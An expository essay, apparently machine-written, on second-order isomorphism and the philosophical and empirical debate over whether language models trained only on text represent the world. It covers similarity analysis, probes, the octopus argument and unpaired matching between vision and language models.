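# Second-order isomorphism and the structure language models inherit from human describers

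## Second-order isomorphism and the path from world to text to model

Second-order isomorphism is a match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things represented. The American psychologist Roger Shepard coined the term in the late 1960s to describe the mind. He claimed that a person's internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. The idea now appears in arguments about language models, which are computer systems that learn from huge collections of text and produce text. A model's internal states for different colours, places or dates often relate to one another much as the colours, places or dates do, although the training text contains only what people wrote about those things. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether this match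 is enough to make the internal states represent the world.

Shepard and Susan Chipman tested the idea in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970). They asked a handful of subjects to judge how similar in shape the two states were in each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 US states. In one condition the subjects were given only the states' names, and in the other they were given the outlines. Shepard and Chipman then analysed both sets of judgements by multidimensional scaling, which represents each item as a point on a map and moves the points until the pairs judged most alike lie closest together and the pairs judged least alike lie furthest apart. The version Shepard helped to invent needs only the order of the judgements, from most to least similar, not how much more alike one pair is than another.

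The two conditions gave nearly the same judgements, and the layout of the states followed recognisable features of their outlines. Since a state's name doesn't resemble its shape, the subjects must have relied on something in memory that preserved the relations among the shapes. The experiment doesn't show whether this was a stored picture, a list of features or something else. The subjects had also seen maps, so the names reminded them of shapes they had seen, whereas a model that learns from text alone has never seen the shapes.

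In the older account of representation, each representation resembles the thing it stands for (first-order resemblance), so the representation of a tomato has something of the tomato's redness and roundness. Shepard and Chipman objected that a copy of a square inside the head doesn't explain how we recognise the square, because something must still recognise the copy as a square. Second-order isomorphism requires only that the relations among representations correspond to the relations among the things they represent.

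The 1970 study compared people's judgements from memory with their judgements from perception, but compared neither with an independent measurement of the states. Shimon Edelman, who worked on computer and human vision, filled much of this gap in the 1990s. He and Florin Cutzu used a computer to generate shapes from numerical parameters, which they chose so that the shapes formed a simple figure, such as a triangle or a star, in the space of possible shapes. Subjects compared pairs of shapes, and multidimensional scaling of their answers recovered the figure. In a variant close to Shepard and Chipman's, subjects first learned a nonsense label for each shape, such as "BON" or "POM", and then compared the shapes from memory with only the labels as prompts. Scaling recovered the figure again, though each of the two experiments of this kind had only six subjects.

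Edelman built a theory of shape perception on such results. It proposes that the visual system contains units tuned to a few reference shapes, and that each unit responds less the more a new shape differs from its own. A shape is represented by its pattern of responses across the units. The pattern doesn't resemble the shape, but similar shapes produce similar patterns. The theory also distinguishes representations that only keep different things distinct from those that preserve each thing's nearest neighbour and those that preserve the full ranking of distances between pairs. With enough points, this ranking almost completely determines their arrangement, apart from its size, position and orientation. *Renewing the respect for similarity*, a later paper in the same line, holds that similarities of this kind exist in the world for a perceiver to find, and that one should judge a representation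 by how well it preserves them.

### Structure, isomorphism and homomorphism

A structure is a set of items together with the relations that hold among them. Take four cities, Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis, and the relation "at least as far north as". Take also the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the relation "at least as great as". Pair Oslo with 4, Berlin with 3, Rome with 2 and Tunis with 1, and write f(x) for the number that goes with city x. Then for any two cities:

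x is at least as far north as y if and only if f(x) ≥ f(y).

A pairing like this, one-to-one and exact in both directions, is an isomorphism. A homomorphism needs only the step from left to right, and it may merge items. If Oslo and Berlin are both paired with 2, and Rome and Tunis with 1, then whenever one city is at least as far north as another, its number is still at least as great. The step back fails, because Berlin's number is at least as great as Oslo's but Berlin is well to the south. Total colour blindness similarly merges shades that differ only in hue. Isomorphisms and homomorphisms are both structure-preserving maps.

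The number 4 doesn't resemble Oslo, and it doesn't need to for the pairing to work. But the same four numbers would fit four people in order of height or four wines in order of price equally well. This is the starting point of Newman's objection, which is about whether structure alone can determine what the numbers represent.

### Comparing two tables of similarities

Exact isomorphisms are rare in data from brains or models, so researchers measure how closely the structures match. Their usual method comes from *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008). Kriegeskorte and his colleagues wanted to compare brain scans with computer models, but nobody knew which unit of a model should correspond to which spot in the brain. They therefore compared tables of dissimilarities instead of the patterns of activity themselves.

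Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out the steps. Record the pattern of activity that each item produces. Compute how far apart the patterns are for every pair of items, and enter the results in a table. Do the same for the other system, then correlate the two tables. Here are the four cities again, with their approximate distances on the ground and a set of invented distances between a model's internal states for them:

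| Pair | Distance (km) | Rank | Distance in model (invented) | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rome–Tunis | 600 | 1 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Oslo–Berlin | 840 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Berlin–Rome | 1,180 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Berlin–Tunis | 1,770 | 4 | 0.55 | 5 |
| Oslo–Rome | 2,010 | 5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Oslo–Tunis | 2,570 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation, a common choice for the last step, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences add up to 8 and n is 6, which gives 0.77. Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders would give a value near 0. The invented model places Tunis too far from Rome, which might happen if people wrote about the two cities in different contexts. The formula uses only ranks, so one column can be in kilometres and the other in arbitrary units. *Multi-voxel pattern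 analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates the point about scale with Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, whose street layouts can be compared even though the cities differ greatly in size.

To judge whether a correlation could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the labels on one table many times and count how often the correlation is at least as strong as the original. Four cities can be ordered in only 24 ways, so real studies use far more items.

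The method doesn't require the researcher to match individual units, but someone still has to match the items. Both tables in the example have a row for Rome–Tunis because the person who made them already knew which internal state went with which city. A high correlation therefore shows that two arrangements agree under a pairing supplied in advance.

### How a model gets vectors from text

These internal states are vectors. A vector is a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. A model's vectors may have thousands of numbers, so the points lie in a space with too many dimensions to draw, but distance and direction are still defined there.

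Static embeddings, the simplest vectors, give each word one fixed vector. A program counts which words occur near each other in a large body of text, then chooses vectors so that words with similar neighbours end up close together. "Oslo" and "Bergen" both occur near "Norway" and "fjord", so their vectors are close, although nobody has told the program that either word names a city. Because each word's vector is fixed, "bank" has the same one whether the sentence is about a riverside or a financial institution.

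Modern language models compute new vectors for each passage. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the basic training task as predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each token begins with a generic vector. The model then passes the vectors through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens in the passage to every vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones. By the later layers, the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether the passage has mentioned a river. The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make that token more probable in future. It repeats this across a body of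 text that often contains trillions of words.

It isn't surprising if training produces vectors that keep nearby cities near one another, even though geography isn't one of its goals. Such vectors make text about train journeys, time zones and weather easier to predict.

To find out whether it has, researchers often use a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a property from a model's vectors. For latitude, they collect the vectors v for a few thousand place names, look up the true latitudes in an atlas, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·v + b comes as close as possible to the true latitude. If the formula also works on places they held back, the vectors carry information about latitude in an easily readable form. Millière and Buckner stress that such a result is only correlational, since a model's states can contain information that plays no part in what the model does. A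 probe also measures something different from a similarity table. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out for brain data, a simple classifier can tell two classes of item apart under many different arrangements of the points, so successfully reading one property doesn't determine most of the arrangement.

### Things, descriptions, vectors

The path from the world to a text-trained model, one trained only on text, has three stages: things and their relations, people's descriptions of them, and the vectors that training extracts from those descriptions. The people who wrote the training text are the model's describers.

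*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports experiments relevant to the step from things to descriptions. The experiments collected human similarity judgements of photographs of natural scenes and of sentences describing those scenes. The sentence judgements predicted brain responses to the photographs, even when the people judging the sentences had never seen the photographs. One-sentence captions therefore preserve much of how the scenes relate to one another. However, the judges could draw on their own visual experience to fill in what the captions left out, so some of the structure may have come from them and not from the words.

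*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews a study by Du and colleagues that bears on the step from descriptions to the model. The study used 4.7 million judgements of which object in a set was the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects and came from people, from ChatGPT-3.5 and from a model that also takes images. Du and colleagues derived a space of 66 dimensions from each group's judgements and found strong agreement between the models' spaces and the human one. Most of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related". The models are old by now, but they already showed this agreement.

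*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest to Shepard and Chipman's two conditions. It compared the similarities models gave for object *words* with similarities derived from people's judgements of *images*. The rank correlation was 0.686 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.612 for Google's smaller Gemma2-9b, and 0.678 for GloVe, a static embedding. GPT-4o was trained partly on images, so it is a poor test of what can be learned from text. GloVe is a much better test because it is built only from counts of neighbouring words, and it did about as well, though a correlation of 0.68 is still far from perfect. All of these studies rely at least partly on human judgement as the standard of comparison. They show that the structure in models resembles the structure in people's judgements. Whether it also matches the structure of the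 things themselves is a separate question, which a probe for latitude addresses more directly.

Researchers have also begun to study how far arrangements repeat inside a single model. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies Shepard and Chipman's distinction to this question. In a first-order correspondence, the vectors of two concepts from different domains would share a direction, while in a second-order correspondence, the two domains would be arranged similarly. The paper tests for the second kind, comparing only rank orders.

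Many systems now train on images and sound as well as text, and many also act through software tools. A model trained only on text is to that extent an idealisation. It remains worth studying because it isolates what descriptions can contribute, and because for many subjects, such as the dates of ancient battles, descriptions are most of what any system or living person has to learn from. It is also not obvious that training on images would settle whether a system represents the world outside language. Millière and Buckner report an argument that such training is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. According to that argument, what matters is whether a system's training history has selected its internal states for carrying information about the world.

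### Two questions and five views

A language model inherits whatever part of the world's structure survives writing and training. It also has a causal connection to the world. Oslo, for example, affected people, who wrote sentences, which shaped the model's vectors. Is the structural match inherited through human descriptions enough for the model to represent the distal object, meaning the thing in the world rather than the text that reached the model? If not, can the causal chain through the writers provide what is missing?

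On the most sceptical view, a text-trained model represents only text, like the octopus in a thought experiment that taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever encountering what they describe. The opposite view is that matching structure is enough, so states whose relations mirror those among cities represent the cities. A more modest position draws on epistemic structural realism, the doctrine in the philosophy of science that we can know the relations among unobserved things but not their nature. On this position, a model can know how colours are related but not what any colour is. Some philosophers argue that a model's word "Oslo" refers to Oslo because the model inherits the reference from human writers, whose own uses go back to the naming of the city. Others hold that a structural match counts as representation only if the system's processing relies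 on the match and succeeds because of it.

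## The view that text-trained models represent only text

On the sceptical view, a text-trained model's internal states represent only words and the ways people combine them, because the model receives nothing else. The vector for "Oslo" represents the word "Oslo" and the contexts in which people use it. If the vectors for cities form something like a map, that is because people's sentences about cities follow a map-like pattern, and the vectors represent that pattern in the sentences.

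### The octopus

The best-known argument for this view comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

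The deception works while A sends small talk, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, though Bender and Koller argue that A alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail at this request.

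The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, meaning the observable marks or sounds of a language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller take it to pair expressions with communicative intents, the things speakers use the expressions to get across.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.

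It follows that a language model can't learn meaning. The first premise is true of a text-trained model by definition, and the second is a fairly broad definition of meaning. The argument depends mostly on the claim that form isn't enough, which Bender and Koller support with two smaller cases. In the first, a model trained on all the valid Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, is asked to run one. In the second, a model trained on English text and on photographs, with nothing to link the two, is asked how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They admit that both tests seem unfair, and say that this is their point, since the training data lack what the tests require. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, so the octopus couldn't learn meaning by listening longer.

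Bender and Koller were writing about understanding a language, which isn't quite the same as having internal states that represent things. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) applies their octopus argument to representation. Williams observes that the argument is most persuasive if a state can represent coconuts only through causal or informational links to them. Anyone who thinks that matching structure can also make a state represent coconuts has a way to resist the argument.

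### The side-effect explanation

Williams, who doesn't hold the text-only view, describes a problem for people who respond that way. One of the matches they cite comes from Abdou and colleagues, who in 2021 compared three language models' internal states for colour words with a standard system of colour coordinates. They found a modest but statistically significant match, in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar states.

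People use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words have a structure that partly matches the structure of the colours. A model that captured only these statistics would match the colours as a side effect. If capturing the statistics is enough to explain everything the model does well, its match with the colours adds nothing to the explanation.

Similarly, an engineer's diagram of a town's telephone cables represents the cables, though it may look a lot like the street map because the cables run under the streets. The engineer can use it to locate a fault because it matches the cables, and it would be just as useful if the council moved the streets and left the cables where they were.

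The side-effect explanation differs from the suggestion that the match is a coincidence. Williams's example of a coincidence is a frog whose brain states happen to be arranged like asteroids in a distant galaxy. Nobody would expect to find that match in other frogs. If the side-effect explanation is right, however, models should match colours, cities and dates repeatedly, so finding more such matches can't count against it. The explanation also doesn't require a model to memorise its training data, only to capture statistical relations among some important groups of words. Static embeddings, which contain little besides such relations, already show some of the same structure.

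### Likely words and true words

The side-effect explanation leaves open what the model is trained to do, and the sceptic's answer is that it is trained to predict words. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gave an early version of this argument, about knowledge and belief rather than meaning, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". On his account, we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. The same goes for a model that follows "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or sends Frodo Baggins home to "the Shire". To a reader, the first answer is a fact about the physical world, the second is the wording of a rhyme and the third is a fact about a novel, but the model's basic task is the same in all three.

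Williams connects this to training, using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that what counts as success for a system depends on which outcomes reinforced its behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Next-word training reinforces a model's behaviour when it agrees with the word that actually came next. If the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, the training reinforces it anyway.

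Williams illustrates the difference with an imaginary change of capital. A model has learned to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. The move broke the model's match with the political facts without making its predictions any worse. The sceptic concludes that the model's success at prediction depended on its match with people's sentences.

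There is some experimental support for the claim that next-word training has no built-in preference for truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced the wrong answers for every problem of a given type. Krestnikov then measured

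P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over every wrong solution the error generator could produce),

where P is the probability the model gives to a solution. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Against random errors, models with 86 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) scored 59.0%. Against the consistent false rules they scored 48.8%, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either condition. So training favoured truth a little when the errors were erratic, and not when they were systematic. That isn't a general law, since another false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution, did lose out slightly to the correct answer. But writing "Warsaw" after the move is a systematic error, because nearly everyone makes the same one.

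### Language as a universe of texts

All of these arguments treat being confined to text as a limitation. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) agrees that models are confined to text but denies that this is a fault. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write. On this definition, language is "a self-contained universe of texts" rather than a map of the physical world, and a language model does its job if it masters the relations within that universe. To use the word "justice" correctly, for example, a model needs only to master the word's connections with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. On this view, a model can be useful without understanding what words mean, just as a calculator is useful without understanding what 1 + 2 means.

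"Justice" is a convenient example, and "turquoise" would be a harder one. Mańczak himself thought that some words must be like the axioms of mathematics. Definitions have to stop somewhere to avoid circularity, so people must take the meanings of a few words as self-evident, and it's hard to see how texts alone could make those meanings self-evident. If language is text, then a model of language is a model of text, but it doesn't follow that the best model of text contains nothing about what the text describes.

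The philosopher Quentin Ruyant reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats language models as tools for learning about something else, like city maps or scientific models. When a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", Ruyant argues that the output represents an English word rather than a kind of astronomical object, and compares reading it as a direct description of the world to finding your way round Brussels with a map of Lisbon. One reason is that models work with tokens, which may be fragments such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired", and a fragment of a word isn't a part of the thing the word names. That reason is weak by itself, because people write about planets with letters, which aren't parts of planets either. Ruyant is also mainly concerned with what a model represents for its users, so the argument doesn't rule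 out that the model's internal states represent something else.

### Whether a good predictor must track the world

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) replies that the octopus story leaves out most of what one would need to know to decide what the octopus represents. The octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, since it can predict who will say what about it. The story doesn't specify whether the octopus has internal states whose structure mirrors the catapult's, whether such states drive its predictions, or whether a selection process shaped them to track the catapult. The paper therefore takes no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult, but it rejects the claim that this is impossible in principle. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the verdict on understanding depends on the theory of meaning one starts from.

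The prediction about the bear also looks wrong now. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a 2019 model, with A's emergency, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. If the advice works, A's willingness to read meaning into it doesn't explain why, though a sceptic can still say that A supplies the meaning.

Texts have causes outside text, so they do not form a self-contained universe. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence as a sample from a distribution that depends on everything a society has sensed and done, so that a model of the sentences implicitly models the output of that whole process. This is true, but a system can learn which sentences are likely without working out which experiences led to them. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the same distinction, between predicting observations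 from other observations and inferring the hidden states of the environment that produced them.

Learning to predict text may nonetheless lead a model to represent more than text. Bender and Koller point out that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that didn't understand their messages would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They intend this as a reason to expect failure, but it is also a reason to expect successful training to find something more compact than memorised replies. A rough layout of Europe is more compact than a list of every sentence anyone might write about a train journey. So the fact that a model is trained to predict words doesn't show that nothing inside it represents cities.

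Shanahan anticipated this reply and answered that, whatever mechanisms emerge, the model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. But this objection is about whether the model can check what it says. Someone locked in a library couldn't go out and check the books either, but could still learn a great deal about Europe from them.

Williams gives an example of how tracking the world could help a model even when the right prediction is a false sentence. Suppose a model has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It could start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Its output would be false, but a state that matched the world would have helped produce it. The model might instead rely only on associations between country words and city words.

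Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's match with the world is only a side effect of its match with word associations. It uses cases where the two structures differ. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could alter a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the word associations more closely, and see which change improves its predictions more. If fitting the real capitals does, the match with the world isn't just a side effect. If the model was trained only to predict the next word, the researcher must score its answers by how well they predict text, because scoring them by truth would test the model on a task it wasn't trained for.

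The training argument is weaker against models also trained on human feedback, as most chatbots are. People rate these models' answers, often partly for honesty, and may rate an answer lower because it is false. Williams concludes that producing true answers can become part of such a model's task. But this only partly resolves the Kraków case, because a rater who hadn't heard about the move would mark "Warsaw" as correct.

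Some evidence suggests that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) used probes to search for directions in models' internal states that separate true sentences from false ones. The large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing their states along these directions reliably changed their behaviour. These results are hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms of a bare language model cannot be sensitive to truth. But most true sentences are also sentences that informed people would write, so a probe for truth may be detecting what people generally accept.

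*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) accepts a version of that possibility, arguing that language models mimic humans' compressed mental picture of the world rather than the world itself. The Kraków case fits this well. After the move, where people believe the Polish government sits would predict what most of them write much better than where it actually sits, so next-word training would favour a model that tracked the belief. Writers mostly have the latitude of Oslo right, so in that case it would make almost no difference whether a model tracked the belief or the fact.

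## The view that matching structure is enough to represent the world

Some philosophers and computer scientists accept that a text-trained model learns only from descriptions, and conclude that it represents the world anyway. They reason that descriptions share structure with the things described, so a model that captures the structure of the descriptions also captures the structure of the things. In steps:

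1. People's descriptions share structure with the world.
2. A language model's internal states share structure with the descriptions.
3. Sharing structure is transitive: if A shares structure with B, and B shares it with C, then A shares it with C.
4. So the model's internal states share structure with the world.
5. Sharing structure with something is enough to represent it.
6. So the model's internal states represent the world.

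The blogger Philosophy Bear (2019) gave an early informal version of this view, with the slogan "Models are transitive". A later paraphrase, quoted in the essay, gives the example that "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals. Philosophy Bear concedes that everyday language matches the world only inexactly, and that strictly only true sentences match it at all, but holds that most of what people say is at least roughly true. The clearest case in the essay is a GPT-2 model trained on written records of chess games. Chess notation follows the rules of the game so strictly that a model of the notation is very nearly a model of the game, though few other subjects have a notation like this.

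The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has defended an academic version of this view since 2022. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, groups Holger Lyre's 2024 work on language models with this view. The match this view relies on is a second-order isomorphism. Søgaard's version requires more than step 5 does, because the match must also help explain why the model performs well. He also thinks links through human speakers fix the reference of some words, such as proper names.

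The text-only sceptic can accept steps 1 to 4 but reject step 5 by arguing that the model matches the world only as a side effect of matching word patterns. Newman's objection that almost anything shares an abstract structure with almost anything else of the same size also challenges step 5. Søgaard replies that a model's measure of distance is fixed, which limits what counts as a match. Structural realists would weaken step 6 to the claim that the model represents relations among things but not the things themselves. Other philosophers accept step 5 only for structure that the system uses, or replace it with a causal chain through human writers. Step 1 depends on how much of the world's structure people put into text. Step 3 holds for exact isomorphisms, because one can follow the first pairing and then the second, but it may fail for approximate matches, which are the only kind real models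 have.

### Weak and strong reference

Søgaard distinguishes inferential meaning, the relations between pieces of text, from referential meaning, the relation between words and what they are about. Knowing that buying a car implies buying a vehicle requires only inferential meaning. He then divides reference into weak and strong. A model has weak reference if its states refer to items in some other representation of the world, such as an image model's states or recordings of brain activity. It has strong reference if its states refer to the world itself. He makes this division because people generally have no direct access to things, only to representations of them. He claims to have evidence that language models have at least weak reference.

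Researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from two sets of word vectors, each built from text in a different language, without any translated examples. Søgaard's main argument is that this would be impossible if models learned only inferential meaning, so they must have learned more.

A match between the structures of two language models doesn't show that either one represents the world. Suppose one model is trained on English and another on Danish, and each learns only how words relate to other words. The English model would still link "milk" with "cow", "cheese" and "breakfast", and the Danish model would link the equivalent Danish words. The two structures might well match even if nothing in either model referred to milk. The world would help explain the match, since English and Danish speakers live among much the same things, but someone who doubts that the models represent the world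 already accepts that it affects what people write. A match between a text model and a model trained on photographs would be better evidence, because photographs aren't made of words.

### Matching without known pairs

Comparing two similarity tables usually requires knowing in advance which items correspond. In unpaired matching, the researcher has two sets of unlabelled points and must work out from the distances alone which point in one set goes with which point in the other. If this succeeds, the structure is distinctive enough to determine the pairing.

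Matching by structure can pick the wrong labels, as the four cities show. Suppose we remove the names from the invented model distances between Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis. There are 24 ways to put the names back, and for each one we can compare the order of the model's six distances with the order of the six distances on the ground. The correct labelling gives a rank correlation of 0.77. Swapping Oslo with Tunis and Berlin with Rome gives 0.94, the highest of all 24, so a researcher who had only the distances would choose a labelling that reverses north and south. The cities lie roughly in a line with a short gap at each end, so reversing their order changes the pattern of distances very little. On the ground, Rome is closer to Tunis than Oslo is to Berlin, and Berlin is closer to Tunis than Oslo is to Rome. The model has both of these the wrong way round, which is enough to make the reversed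 labelling fit better.

Gromov–Wasserstein matching, a standard method, uses the sizes of the distances and not just their order. Write X(i, j) for the distance between items i and j in one space, Y for distances in the other, and π for a way of pairing the items. In its simplest form, the method looks for the π that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j))]², taken over every pair of items i and j.

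A perfect match scores 0. Ten items can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, and no known method reliably finds the best pairing for large sets.

The first successes in matching structure were between languages. Søgaard explains that researchers began with a few known translations, such as the numbers from 1 to 50, and used them to line up one language's word vectors with another's. Later they dropped the known translations and trained two networks against each other. One network moves vectors from the first language into the space of the second, and the other is trained to distinguish the moved vectors from the second language's own. Training continues until the second network can no longer distinguish them. A word's likely translation is then the second-language word whose vector is closest to its moved vector.

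Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended this to whole passages, using embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. Their system, vec2vec, learned to translate between two models' vectors from a million examples of each, made from different passages. It too trains competing networks, but it adds three requirements. A vector moved into an intermediate space shared by the two models, and then back into its own, must come out nearly unchanged. A vector translated into the other model's space and back must return to roughly where it started. Translation must also preserve the similarities between vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed either the second or the third requirement, accuracy fell to zero. With the full method, the translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of the other 8,191 candidates in 82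 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the models.

Vec2vec did worse in other conditions. On medical records, which were unlike its training text, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the pair of models. When one of the models was CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, point out that without known pairs nobody can tell which run is best. Averaged over runs, vec2vec did only a little better than chance in their tests, while their own method solved the same task almost perfectly. The two spaces therefore had matching structure that vec2vec often failed to find. But both models in these tests had learned from text, so the matching structure could come from a shared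 model of the world or from a shared model of language.

### Matching words with pictures

One of Bender and Koller's cases was a model trained on text and unlinked photographs. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, argue that the case fails if the two kinds of representation have similar structure. They compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. For each of several thousand concepts, they averaged a vision model's vectors for pictures of the concept and a language model's vectors for its name in Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 per cent of the concepts to find the rotation that best aligned the picture vectors with the word vectors. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can align the two sets well only if they are already arranged alike.

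They then tested the rotation on the remaining concepts, with 79,059 candidate words. For the best pair of models, a correct word was among the 100 nearest for 64 per cent of concepts, compared with under 1 per cent for simple baselines, and was the nearest for about one concept in twenty. Results were better for larger language models and worse for words with several meanings, as one would expect if those words' vectors average over their meanings. However, Li and colleagues used known pairs to find the rotation. A few hundred were enough to do well above chance, but every method they tried without pairs failed.

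Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, succeeded on small problems with Gromov–Wasserstein matching. They averaged the picture vectors for each of ten everyday categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, and matched these averages to vectors for the category names. The best vision model reached 80 per cent accuracy on one collection of pictures and 100 per cent on another, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For larger problems, they first selected categories that the vision and language models arranged alike, and accuracy still fell as the number of categories grew. This selection required knowing the correct matches, so the larger tests show only that some sets of concepts can be matched without paired examples. They also warn that symmetries can make a match ambiguous, as in the example of the four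 cities.

The 2026 method from Schnaus and colleagues, called GeoWarP, handles individual pictures and captions and doesn't need category labels:

1. Sort a sample of picture vectors into 30 clusters, and do the same for caption vectors.
2. Pair the clusters so that the similarities among picture clusters best fit the similarities among caption clusters. Repeat with fresh samples and average the results.
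3. Use this rough correspondence to guess a caption for each picture.
4. Find the rotation that best lays the pictures over their guessed captions.
5. Guess the captions again from the new positions, and go back to step 4. Continue for 100 rounds.

After this, about 15 per cent of captions on average were closer to a picture than its own caption was. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, gets 0.06 per cent. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, so that no picture's own caption was present during matching, GeoWarP's figure rose to about 24 per cent. GeoWarP tends to get the type of scene or the broad category of object right but miss the details. It also provides no way to confirm that a match has succeeded, because unpaired data can't reliably show whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

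These results weaken Bender and Koller's case by showing that unpaired text and photographs contain information that links them. However, unpaired matching has so far recovered far too little of it to count the jumping dogs in a photograph. The captions were also unusually well suited to matching because they were written to describe pictures, while most text on the web doesn't describe a visible scene.

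### The platonic representation hypothesis

Much of this work builds on the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If they are right, the convergence would support step 4 without relying on steps 1 to 3, because models trained on different inputs would have similar representations as a result of modeling the same world.

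Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many were the same items. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap was still small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For the main pair of models they tested, the overlap was 13.5 per cent, or between one and two neighbours out of ten, against about 1 per cent by chance.

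When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell to 0.8 per cent. The nearest neighbour of a car in a small collection may be the only other car, but in a large one the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose and the language model's a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours, so larger collections don't destroy agreement in general. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that detail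 missing from the captions doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the match kept rising with newer language models. It levelled off when they ranked models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the rise partly continued when they ranked them by how well they predicted text.

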